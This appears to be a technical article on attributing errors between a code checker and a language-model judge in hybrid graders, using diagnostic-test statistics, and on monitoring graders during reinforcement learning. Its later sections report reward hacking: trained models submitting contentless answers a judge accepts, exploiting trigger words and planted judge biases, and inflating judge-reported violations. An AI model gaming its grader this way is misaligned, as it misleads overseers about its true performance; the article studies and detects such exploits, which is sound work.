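*Theoria* (2026), a system that verifies reasoning one rewriting step at a time, illustrates how combining methods can reduce coverage. Its developers compared it with two judges that assess each solution as a whole. At least one of the three methods made an error on 15 problems, but all three failed on only two of them. The paper describes 87% of the errors as recoverable by combining methods, but to recover all of these, a developer would have to know which method was right on each problem. A developer can more practically require *Theoria*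 and one of the judges to agree. This raised precision by four to five percentage points, to 95–96%, but covered only 42–47% of cases.

Abstaining helps only if someone reviews the unresolved cases. If the constructed hybrid recorded all 116 disagreements as rejections, it would accept only what both components accept. This is the same as the veto rule, so it would make the same 137 errors.

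## Estimating the shares with a limited number of expert labels

A developer with only a few expert labels can find errors quickly by using them all on outputs where the checker and the judge disagree, since exactly one of the two must be wrong there. But labeling only these outputs is a poor way to estimate how many errors the hybrid makes or how many each component causes.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

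In the constructed example, an expert who reviews only the 116 disagreements finds 56 of the rescue rule's 133 errors but misses the 77 that the checker and judge share. If the developer assumes that agreed verdicts are right, the rescue rule appears to have an error rate of 5.6% instead of 13.3%.

| | All outputs labeled | Only disagreements labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's errors | 130 | 53 |
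| Judge's errors | 140 | 63 |
| Rescue rule's errors | 133 | 56 |
| Errors a perfect checker would remove | 53 | 8 |
| Errors a perfect judge would remove | 93 | 48 |
| Judge's Shapley share | 65% | 86% |
| Interaction term | −13 | 0 |

The review also distorts the attribution, because every error it finds belongs to one component alone and the interaction term is therefore zero by construction. The checker seems barely worth repairing, although a perfect checker would remove 53 errors.

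Medical researchers call this method discrepant analysis. They compare a new test with an existing one, accept the result where the two agree, and use a further test to settle the rest. Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, endorses a demonstration by McAdam that the method can greatly inflate a test's measured accuracy. According to *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, the bias usually favors the new test. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, explain that the bias arises because the new test helps to define the reference used to evaluate it. They still found discrepant analysis preferable in some scenarios to other methods that lack a perfect reference.

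Some studies still use the method. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports further tests on 62 discrepant results, after which the panel's agreement with the comparison methods on positive samples improved to 95.3%. The tests left 34 of the discrepancies unresolved. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* avoids the problem by reporting what its investigation of discrepancies found without recalculating the panel's accuracy.

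Leaving out the unlabeled outputs doesn't help either. The expert finds 56 errors among the 116 disagreements, which would suggest an error rate of 48%. Medical statisticians call this partial verification bias. It arises, for example, when doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test for prostate cancer is above a threshold, so the biopsies reveal little about the cancers that the test misses.

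Begg and Greenes proposed a correction, which *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes for several tests at once. Researchers group patients by their test results, calculate the share of verified patients in each group who have the disease, and apply that share to the group's unverified patients. With a checker and a judge, the groups are the four combinations of verdicts, or verdict cells. The correction doesn't work if experts review only disagreements, because the two agreement cells then have no labels from which to calculate a share.

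To get around this, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) suggests that test makers verify either a random subset of patients, or all disagreements plus a random sample of agreements, and then adjust the estimates.

The correction also assumes that the choice of what to verify depends only on the test results. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that the shares become biased if other information about the patient affects that choice. A developer who labels the outputs that users complained about would have this problem, because those outputs are probably worse than others with the same verdicts.

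### Sampling all four verdict cells

A developer can estimate the hybrid's error rate as follows:

1. Run both components on every output and count the outputs in each verdict cell.
2. Draw a random sample from each cell, and have the expert label it without seeing the verdicts.
3. For each cell *h*, calculate *p*ₕ, the share of labeled outputs that the hybrid graded wrongly.
4. Multiply each *p*ₕ by *W*ₕ, the cell's share of all outputs, and add the results: *p* = Σ *W*ₕ*p*ₕ.
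5. Calculate the standard error, where *n*ₕ is the number of labels in the cell: √(Σ *W*ₕ² *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ).

Suppose there are 10,000 outputs in the same proportions as the example, and the expert labels 50 from each cell. (The original 1,000 would not be enough, since the checker alone accepts only 23 of them.) A typical result under the rescue rule would be:

| Verdicts | Share of outputs | Errors in 50 labels | Contribution to the error rate |
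|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 52.7% | 3 | 3.2 points |
| Only the checker accepts | 2.3% | 17 | 0.8 points |
| Only the judge accepts | 9.3% | 26 | 4.8 points |
| Both reject | 35.7% | 6 | 4.3 points |

The estimated error rate is 13.1%, with a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% interval of about 8% to 18%. Without the weights, the same labels would give an estimate of 26% (52/200). The judge's Shapley share is about 66%, which is its own 4.8 points plus half of the 7.5 points of shared errors, divided by the 13.1-point total.

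The developer can also distribute the 200 labels differently. The standard error of the error rate is smallest when the number of labels in each cell is proportional to *W*ₕ√(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)). The table below lists the cells in the same order as above. The standard errors are calculated from the example's true error rates, and those for the judge's share are approximate.

| Method | Labels per cell | Standard error of the error rate | Standard error of the judge's share |
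|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 105, 5, 19, 71 | 2.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Fixed in proportion to cell size | 105, 5, 19, 71 | 2.2 points | 4.2 points |
| Equal numbers | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 2.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Optimal for the error rate | 83, 7, 31, 79 | 2.1 points | 3.7 points |

The optimal allocation assigns 162 of the 200 labels to the two cells where the checker and the judge agree. Errors are less common there, but these cells hold 88% of the outputs, so a small mistake in their estimated error rates matters more than a large one in the other cells. The gain over simple random sampling is modest, equivalent to about 50 extra labels.

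Labeling equal numbers from each cell gives the least precise error rate of the four methods but the most precise estimate of the judge's share. That share depends heavily on the disagreement cells, where each error belongs to only one component. A developer who mainly wants to know what to repair therefore benefits from labeling more disagreements than one who wants to report an error rate.

Calculating the optimal allocation requires the error rates that the developer is trying to estimate. A small pilot can supply rough values, but if it finds no errors in a cell, such as the outputs that both components accept, the formula will assign that cell no further labels. The developer would then be ignoring shared errors again, so every cell needs a minimum number of labels.

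### Rare errors and paired comparisons

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works poorly for a cell with few errors. For 3 errors in 50 labels, it runs from −0.6% to 12.6%. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of labels and *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

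This gives 2.1% to 16.2%. If the expert had found no errors, the usual interval would have zero width, whereas Wilson's would run from 0% to 7.1%. In the cell where both components accept, 7.1% would mean 38 shared false accepts per 1,000 outputs, so finding no errors in 50 labels wouldn't rule out the example's actual number, 32.

Weighting also magnifies the effect of chance. Each error the expert finds among the 50 labels in this cell stands for about 105 of the 10,000 outputs, so one more or one fewer changes the estimated error rate by about one percentage point. Medical studies have the same problem, and the simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* showed that corrections for verification bias fail when there are few false negatives.

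Some comparisons need only the disagreements. Shared errors add equally to the checker's total and the judge's, so they cancel out when the developer asks which component makes fewer errors. McNemar's test uses this fact. If *m* is the number of outputs that only the checker gets wrong and *k* the number that only the judge gets wrong, the test statistic is:

(*m* − *k*)² / (*m* + *k*)

In the original 1,000 outputs, *m* is 53 and *k* is 63, so the statistic is 100/116 = 0.86. If the components were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 35% of the time. The checker makes ten fewer errors, but this difference is too small to show that it is better overall. The labels do show that the components make different kinds of errors. Among good outputs, only the checker is wrong on 45 and only the judge on 15, a difference that would arise by chance about once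 in 10,000 times. Among bad outputs, only the checker is wrong on 8 and only the judge on 48, a difference that would arise by chance even less often.

The same test can compare the rescue rule with the checker alone. They differ only on the 93 outputs that the judge accepts and the checker rejects. The rescue rule is right on 45 of these and the checker on 48, a difference easily explained by chance (*p* = 0.76). This comparison requires expert labels for only those 93 outputs, but it does not give either grader's error rate. *Diagnostic accuracy of LiquidArray MTB-XDR VER1.0 for the detection of Mycobacterium tuberculosis* similarly separates comparing methods from estimating their accuracy. It uses McNemar's test to compare two DNA extraction methods, and leaves repeat tests of discrepant results out of its main analysis.

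McNemar's test in this form requires labels for all the disagreements or for a simple random sample of them. If the developer sampled the two disagreement cells at different rates, the comparison needs the same cell weights used to estimate the error rate.

### What the verdicts show without expert labels

Without expert labels, the developer has only the number of outputs in each verdict cell: 527, 23, 93 and 357. These add up to 1,000, so only three are free to vary, but there are five unknowns: the share of good outputs, two false-reject rates and two false-accept rates. Correlated errors add two more, the conditional covariances among good and bad outputs. Hudak, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests*, express all eight cells of the joint table in terms of these seven quantities. With expert verdicts, the eight counts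 provide seven free numbers, exactly enough to find all the unknowns.

The four counts alone could come from very different graders. If the checker were perfect, the judge would have made all 116 errors and the rescue rule 93, whereas if the judge were perfect, the checker would have made all 116 and the rescue rule only 23. The 116 disagreements do mean that the checker and the judge made at least 116 errors between them, so at least one of them must have an error rate of at least 5.8%.

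Hui and Walter showed how to get further by applying the same two tests to two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* uses their design. For a hybrid grader, let π be the share of good outputs in a population, *r* a component's false-reject rate and *f* its false-accept rate, with C for the checker and J for the judge. Then:

P(both accept) = π(1 − *r*_C)(1 − *r*_J) + (1 − π)*f*_C*f*_J

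The other cells have similar formulas. The two populations provide three free numbers each, and there are now six unknowns: four error rates and two shares of good outputs. The method assumes that the populations have different shares of good outputs but the same error rates, and that the components' errors are independent within each class.

The last assumption is the most damaging one for the constructed example. Suppose the developer adds a second batch in which only 40% of outputs are good, while the components make errors in the same pattern as before. Solving the six equations gives:

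| | True value | Hui–Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's false-reject rate | 15% | 7.2% |
| Checker's false-accept rate | 10% | 2.2% |
| Judge's false-reject rate | 10% | 2.8% |
| Judge's false-accept rate | 20% | 12.8% |
| Rescue rule's error rate in the first batch | 13.3% | 6.2% |

The method treats nearly all agreements as correct, because independent components with these error rates would share only about two errors per 1,000 outputs. The result is almost as misleading as the 5.6% from reviewing only the disagreements. The estimates also reproduce the observed counts exactly, so the developer could not detect the problem by checking the fit.

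Adding more batches wouldn't solve this. Each batch is a mixture of the same two patterns of verdicts, one for good outputs and one for bad, and without the independence assumption, many pairs of patterns could produce all the mixtures. With a third component, a single batch would give seven free numbers for seven unknowns, but only if all three components made independent errors. Subtil and colleagues cite work by Albert and Dodd in which models with different assumptions about correlation fit the data equally well but gave different estimates of accuracy.

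*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding in advance which tests are dependent, based on how they work. This is hard for a checker and a judge because the correlation can vary widely between judges, as it did in the mathematics study by Huang and colleagues.

The other two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. To get batches with different shares of good outputs, a developer might use one weak agent and one strong agent. But a judge's error rates can depend on which agent wrote the outputs, so they would probably differ between the batches. Two similar agents would make equal error rates more plausible but might produce nearly the same share of good outputs. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test* describes this problem in a study of a parasitic disease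 in livestock. Animals in abattoirs and live animals had similar infection rates, so the researchers merged the two groups and relied partly on prior assumptions about a test's accuracy.

### When the expert is wrong too

An expert who mislabels an output that both components graded correctly adds a false shared error to the joint table. Real shared errors go missing from the table when the expert makes the same mistake as both components. If experts overlook a wrong date in 20 of the 32 bad cancellation reports that both components accept, the rescue rule appears to make 113 errors instead of 133, and having the same experts label more outputs would not reveal the other 20.

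When the expert repeats a mistake that only one component made, the table counts the error against the other component instead. In the example, the judge makes 140 errors and the checker 130. If the expert repeats five of the 63 mistakes that only the judge makes, both components appear to make 135 errors. If the expert repeats 40 of them, the judge appears to make 100 errors and the checker 170.

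Labels from a language model can favor the judge in this way, as noted earlier for GPT-4o's labels in the mathematics study. A test suite used as the ground truth favors a checker that runs similar tests. The FDA recommends that makers of diagnostic tests report "agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity when they compare a new test with something other than an accepted reference standard. Under that recommendation, a judge's score against GPT-4o's labels would be reported as its rate of agreement with GPT-4o.

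Subtil and colleagues derive the size of the bias. Let *b* be the share of outputs that are bad, *e* the share of bad outputs that the expert wrongly calls good, and *G* the share of all outputs that the expert calls good. Let *J* be the judge's acceptance rate for good outputs minus its acceptance rate for bad ones, and let *c* be the covariance between the judge's and the expert's mistakes, averaged over both classes. The judge's measured acceptance rate for good outputs then differs from the true one by:

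(*c* − *beJ*) / *G*

A similar formula applies to bad outputs. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the expert's, *c* is zero and the judge looks worse than it is. If the judge repeats enough of the expert's mistakes, it looks better. For the judge in the example, with an expert who mislabels 5% of each class:

| Expert's mistakes | Judge's measured false-reject rate | Judge's measured false-accept rate |
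|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% |
| Independent of the judge's | 12.4% | 25.1% |
| Mostly repeated by the judge (*c* = 0.03) | 7.3% | 17.8% |

A developer who roughly knows how accurate the labels are, but not how their mistakes relate to the judge's, can calculate a range. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) does this for a rapid COVID-19 test that missed 15.4% of the infections found by a PCR test. If the PCR test never gives a false positive but misses 10% of infections, the rapid test finds 84.6% of the other 90%, or 76.1% of all infections. Its true miss rate is 23.9% if it finds none of the infections that the PCR test misses. The number of people who tested positive only on the rapid test limits how many of those infections it could have found, so its true miss rate is at least 20%, which is still higher than the published 15.4%.

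Obradović can narrow such ranges by assuming that the two tests tend to make the same mistakes. This assumption could be reasonable when the judge and the labeler are both language models. To use the method, the developer must first learn how accurate the labels are, for example by having several specialists review a random sample with more time and better evidence.

### Correcting a pipeline with one component's error rates

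In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for grading errors using a small set of labels. They studied 2,583 emails between language models running competing vending businesses in a simulation. A judge looked for threats, collusion, manipulation and false claims. Another model call then extracted factual claims, which code compared with the simulator's records. The code could flag an email that the judge had passed. The pipeline flagged 12.58% of the emails.

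To validate the judge, one of the researchers labeled 50 emails. The judge's sensitivity, the share of misaligned emails that it flagged, was 0.571, and its specificity, the share of other emails that it passed, was 0.977. These figures fit 4 of 7 misaligned emails and 42 of 43 others. The standard correction for a grader with known error rates is:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

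Li and colleagues report a corrected rate of 18.7%, with a 95% interval from 6.7% to 55.7%. The interval is wide because the sensitivity was estimated from only seven emails. The Wilson interval for 4 out of 7 runs from 25% to 84%, and varying only the sensitivity over that range would move the corrected rate from about 45% to 12.5%. The Wilson interval for the specificity extends down to 88%, and a judge that wrongly flagged 12% of harmless emails could account for nearly all the flags even if no emails were misaligned.

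Li and colleagues state that the correction applies only to the judge, not to the pipeline's final rate. However, the formula gives their figure of 18.7% when the flagged share is set to 12.58%, which is the final rate and includes emails that only the code flagged. They appear to have applied the judge's error rates to the whole pipeline's output.

The labels couldn't have measured the code's errors, because the researcher judged the emails by their text. In an audit of nine emails that the code had flagged, every decision depended on the simulator's records, and none of the false claims was apparent from the text alone. If the code correctly flagged a lie about a past payment, a reader without the records would probably have called the email harmless, and the comparison would have counted the flag as false.

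Li and colleagues also repeated the analysis with judges from two other companies, which agreed with the original labels on 93% and 94% of all emails. But on the 50 validation emails, all three judges gave the same top-level classifications and so missed the same three misaligned emails. The researcher who labeled those emails had also written the codebook that the judges followed, so any gap in the codebook could affect the labels and all three judges alike. To correct the final rate, Li and colleagues would need people who can consult the simulator's records to label emails drawn from all four combinations of the judge's and the code's verdicts.

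## How attribution shifts when a model is trained against the grader

An attribution made on a fixed sample depends on how often each kind of output occurs in that sample. When a developer uses the grader's verdicts as rewards, training changes those frequencies, because it makes accepted outputs more common whether or not they are good. The component that caused most errors before training may cause few afterwards, even if neither component has changed.

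Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the grader accepts two of eight answers, one good and one bad. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.58. Both accepted answers have an advantage of 1.73, so training reinforces the bad one as strongly as the good one.

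Selection has a similar effect without any training. In the constructed example, bad outputs that only the judge accepts make up 4.8% of all outputs. A developer who keeps only the 643 outputs that the rescue rule accepts raises their share to 7.5%.

### The example after training

Suppose a model trained under the rescue rule learns to produce a kind of bad output that the judge wrongly accepts, and the number of such outputs rises tenfold. If the other counts stay the same, the batch grows from 1,000 to 1,432 outputs.

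| Under the rescue rule | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs that only the judge accepts | 48 | 480 |
| All false accepts | 88 | 520 |
| Share of false accepts due to the judge alone | 55% | 92% |
| Bad outputs among all accepted outputs | 14% | 48% |
| Judge's false-accept rate | 20% | 62% |
| Checker's false-accept rate | 10% | 5% |
| Errors a perfect judge would remove | 93 | 525 |
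| Errors a perfect checker would remove | 53 | 53 |

The checker's false-accept rate halves only because the batch now contains more bad outputs that it rejects. Phi between the two components' verdicts on bad outputs falls from 0.50 to 0.09, although they still share 32 false accepts. The best combination rule also changes. Before training, the rescue rule made three more errors than the checker alone. After training, it makes 565, while the checker alone still makes 130.

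Under the veto rule, the model can gain only from the 32 bad outputs that both components accept. If these became ten times as frequent, bad outputs would rise from 6% to 39% of all accepted outputs, and phi among bad outputs would rise from 0.50 to 0.84. Repairing either component would stop all of these false accepts.

A developer who monitors only disagreements would notice the problem under the rescue rule, where the disagreement rate rises from 11.6% to 38%. Under the veto rule, the rate falls to 9%, so the grader would seem more reliable.

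The checker's veto also gives little protection on tasks where there is little for it to check. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes training with a verifier that combines exact checks with judged ones. In search tasks, where a successful agent takes only one action that changes anything, the agent learned to write outputs that overwhelmed the judge. Adding another judged check stopped this in later runs.

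Training can also hide a checker's false rejects. Some of the 58 studies reviewed in *Checking the Checkers* found that models learned to switch language or add formatting to satisfy a checker. If the number of good outputs that both components reject fell from 45 to 5, perfecting the checker would remove 13 errors instead of 53. The checker would still reject the same kinds of valid answers, but the model would write fewer of them.

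### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

False accepts may become more common during training, depending on what triggers them. *Checking the Checkers* calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is good or bad, and systematic if it also depends on some other property, such as the output's format. A systematic false accept is exploitable if the model can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce that trigger.

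With random errors, a good output earns on average one minus the false-reject rate, and a bad output earns the false-accept rate. The difference, *J*, determines how strongly training favors good outputs:

*J* = 1 − false-reject rate − false-accept rate

In the constructed example, *J* is 0.705 for the rescue rule and 0.745 for the veto rule, so a model would learn at about the same speed under both if all errors were random. In one study covered by the review, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a model's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

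The distinction between random and systematic errors comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which added errors to a checker for arithmetic. When the checker accepted any answer containing a certain trigger word, the trained model solved 0.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. With a different trigger, it solved 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger earned and how often the model produced it before training.

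The size of a cell in the joint error table is a poor guide to which errors will grow during training. The 8 bad outputs that only the checker accepts could multiply faster than the 48 that only the judge accepts if those 8 share a property that is easy to reproduce. Chance also matters. *Checking the Checkers* reports that five of ten training runs against one judge collapsed on math problems, so the same grader can be exploited in one run and not in another.

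*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as training that raises the average bias. In its experiments, according to *Checking the Checkers*, the models exploited six of the eight biases planted in judges, after 68 to 478 training steps.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

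Some systematic false accepts don't become more common during training. Zhang trained a small coding model in five runs with rewards from the original tests, about three per problem, and in five others with rewards from about 105 extra tests per problem. After 400 steps, the original tests had given 8.37 percentage points more reward than the extra tests. But on new problems, scored with the extra tests, the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). False accepts made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no detectable trend.

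Right and wrong programs that passed in the same group received the same reward, so the reward did not favor the wrong ones. In about 12% of the groups with a passing program, every passing program was wrong, so only wrong code was rewarded, but these groups did not become more common. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, which suggests that training reinforced existing mistakes without teaching new ones.

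An attribution made before training remained useful here. Zhang had sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured how often a passing program failed the extra tests. These rates predicted which problems would produce rewarded false accepts during training (rank correlation 0.80).

The experiment covered models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and used no judge, so it provides little evidence about hybrids or larger models. The extra tests were also an unreliable substitute for an expert verdict. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs counted as false accepts and confirmed only 48% as wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests or their inputs.

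*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training with rubric judges is also robust to wrong rewards, but it does not examine which errors lead to which outcomes. The evidence overall is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that train a model use one from the Qwen family. The review also treats a shift in a checker's error rates during training as a hypothesis, because most published rates come from fixed sets of outputs.

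### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with their math checker alone and with rescue-rule hybrids. One hybrid used a judge they had fine-tuned. For DeepscaleR, the comparison hybrid used an untuned DeepSeek model, and for the other two data sets it used a judge that another group had fine-tuned. The first two rows give average accuracy on six math benchmarks, and the last row gives accuracy on a science benchmark.

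| Training data | Before training | Checker alone | Comparison hybrid | Hybrid with Huang's fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the untuned DeepSeek model on a fixed sample of the checker's rejections, but gave worse results in training. At each checkpoint, they had GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training problems and compared this "oracle" reward with the training reward. On DeepscaleR, the two diverged after about 450 steps, when the training reward rose sharply and the oracle reward eventually fell steeply. The model had learned to submit answers with no mathematical content, which the judge accepted. The rewards diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified.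 The table gives the best checkpoint of each run, so it understates the damage by the end of training.

The comparison runs indicate that the tuned judge was at fault. All the DeepscaleR hybrids used the same checker, and the training reward stayed close to the oracle when the checker was used alone or with the untuned judge. A removal experiment like this requires a full training run for each version of the grader. Huang and colleagues don't report the two components' verdicts separately. If they had, a single run could have shown whether the number of answers accepted only by the judge was growing.

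False accepts and false rejects also offset each other in the gap between the two rewards. In the constructed example, 13.3% of the grades are wrong before training, but the gap would be only 4.3 percentage points. After training, the gap would be 33 points.

Testing the judge against known exploits didn't predict the failure well either. Fine-tuning lowered the judge's acceptance of meaningless text from 20.8% to 10.6%, but such text was one of the two main exploits when the model was trained against that judge. Acceptance of the other exploit rose only from 23.6% to 29.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model they trained was too weak to exploit the untuned judge, but that doesn't explain why it could exploit the fine-tuned judge, whose measured weaknesses were similar.

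A judge that returns a verdict without writing out its reasoning did better, accepting at most 1.1% of answers in each main attack category. When Huang and colleagues used it in a hybrid, the training reward stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the oracle.

### Separating the judge's verdicts from the code's

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to audit a flight-booking agent. The auditor talks to the agent as a customer and earns a reward when the agent breaks one of 20 company policies. During training, code checked compliance with 16 of the policies, and code and a model judge together checked the other four. If the grader wrongly reports a violation, the effect is the same as a false accept, because the auditor is rewarded for a violation that didn't happen.

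One of the judged policies requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before it changes a booking. During training with GRPO, the number of violations that the judge reported rose from 133 to 302. A program that looked for booking changes without prior confirmation found none. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues were able to trace the increase to the judge by counting its reports for each policy and comparing them with the program's findings. From the total reward alone, the auditor would have seemed to be getting better at finding violations.

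Two annotators also labeled a sample of cases from all four judged policies and agreed on 207 of 208. In those 207 cases, the judge missed 4 violations and wrongly reported 121, a false report in 73% of the cases without a violation. All of its reports of confirmation policy violations in this sample were wrong. The judge had passed an earlier check in which its repeated verdicts agreed more than 90% of the time, but that check measured only consistency.

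The program's zero is weaker evidence than it seems because the agent made 461 searches but only nine bookings or holds in the final evaluation of the GRPO-trained auditor, which left the program almost nothing to check. The program might also miss violations that depend on the meaning of the conversation. The human labels support blaming the judge, but the annotators were among the paper's authors. They also did not label separate samples from each checkpoint, so the labels can't show whether the judge's error rate changed during training.

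The counts also do not explain how the auditor obtained more false reports. Training gradually lengthened the conversations, which could have given the judge more chances to report a violation. But a second algorithm, DPO, which learns only from the best and worst message in each group, used the same schedule and showed no increase in false reports. This makes length alone an unlikely explanation and suggests that the choice of algorithm affects whether a model exploits a judge.

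The judge's failure had little effect on the study's main result. When Mishra, Sharma and colleagues replaced all the judge's verdicts with programs, the best auditors' coverage fell from 60% to 55% of the policies, and the ranking of methods stayed the same. Coverage counts each policy once, however often an auditor triggers it, so it was much less inflated than a total count of violations would have been.

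### Measuring attribution during training

A developer can keep the attribution current with the following routine:

1. Store the checker's verdict, the judge's verdict and the final grade for every output during training. Under the rescue rule, also run the judge on a random sample of the outputs that the checker accepts, because the shared false accepts are among them.
2. At each checkpoint, have the current model answer a fixed set of problems, and count the outputs in each of the four verdict cells.
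3. Rebuild the joint error table from expert labels sampled in every cell, as described in the previous section.
4. Run the current grader on an older set of labeled outputs. If its error rates there haven't changed, any change in step 3 comes from the model's outputs. If they have, the grader itself has changed, perhaps through a new version of the judge.
5. Track shared false accepts separately, both as a share of all outputs and as a share of the outputs that both components accept.

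The verdict counts need no expert labels, so a developer can update them often. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly recommends logging the rate of each kind of violation separately and setting alerts on those rates as well as on total reward. Since models exploited some planted biases within 68 steps, a check every few hundred steps could come too late.

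A developer can save expert time by using a stronger judge between rounds of labeling. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps with a judge from a different model family. It tracks the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the stronger judge rejects, and treats a growing gap between the two judges' scores as a sign of reward hacking, on the grounds that a fixed bias only shifts a judge's scores by a constant.

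That reasoning doesn't apply to pass/fail verdicts with fixed error rates. In the constructed example, the judge's acceptance rate is two percentage points too high when 60% of outputs are good. If only 30% were good, it would be 11 points too high with the same false-accept and false-reject rates. The developer therefore needs to compare error rates separately for good and bad outputs.

With 50 labels from the cell where both components accept, the expert would typically find about 3 shared false accepts at the start. If these became ten times as frequent, the expert would find about 20, a clear change. If they only doubled, the expert would find about 6, and the 95% Wilson interval of 6% to 24% would overlap widely with the original interval of 2% to 16%. Pooling labels from several checkpoints would help detect a slow increase but delay the warning.

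Whoever labels these outputs must also judge each output as a whole, not just reapply the grader's rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trained model could satisfy more of a rubric's criteria while its answers became less accurate, relevant or concise. Using a strong judge in training only roughly halved the decline in overall quality.
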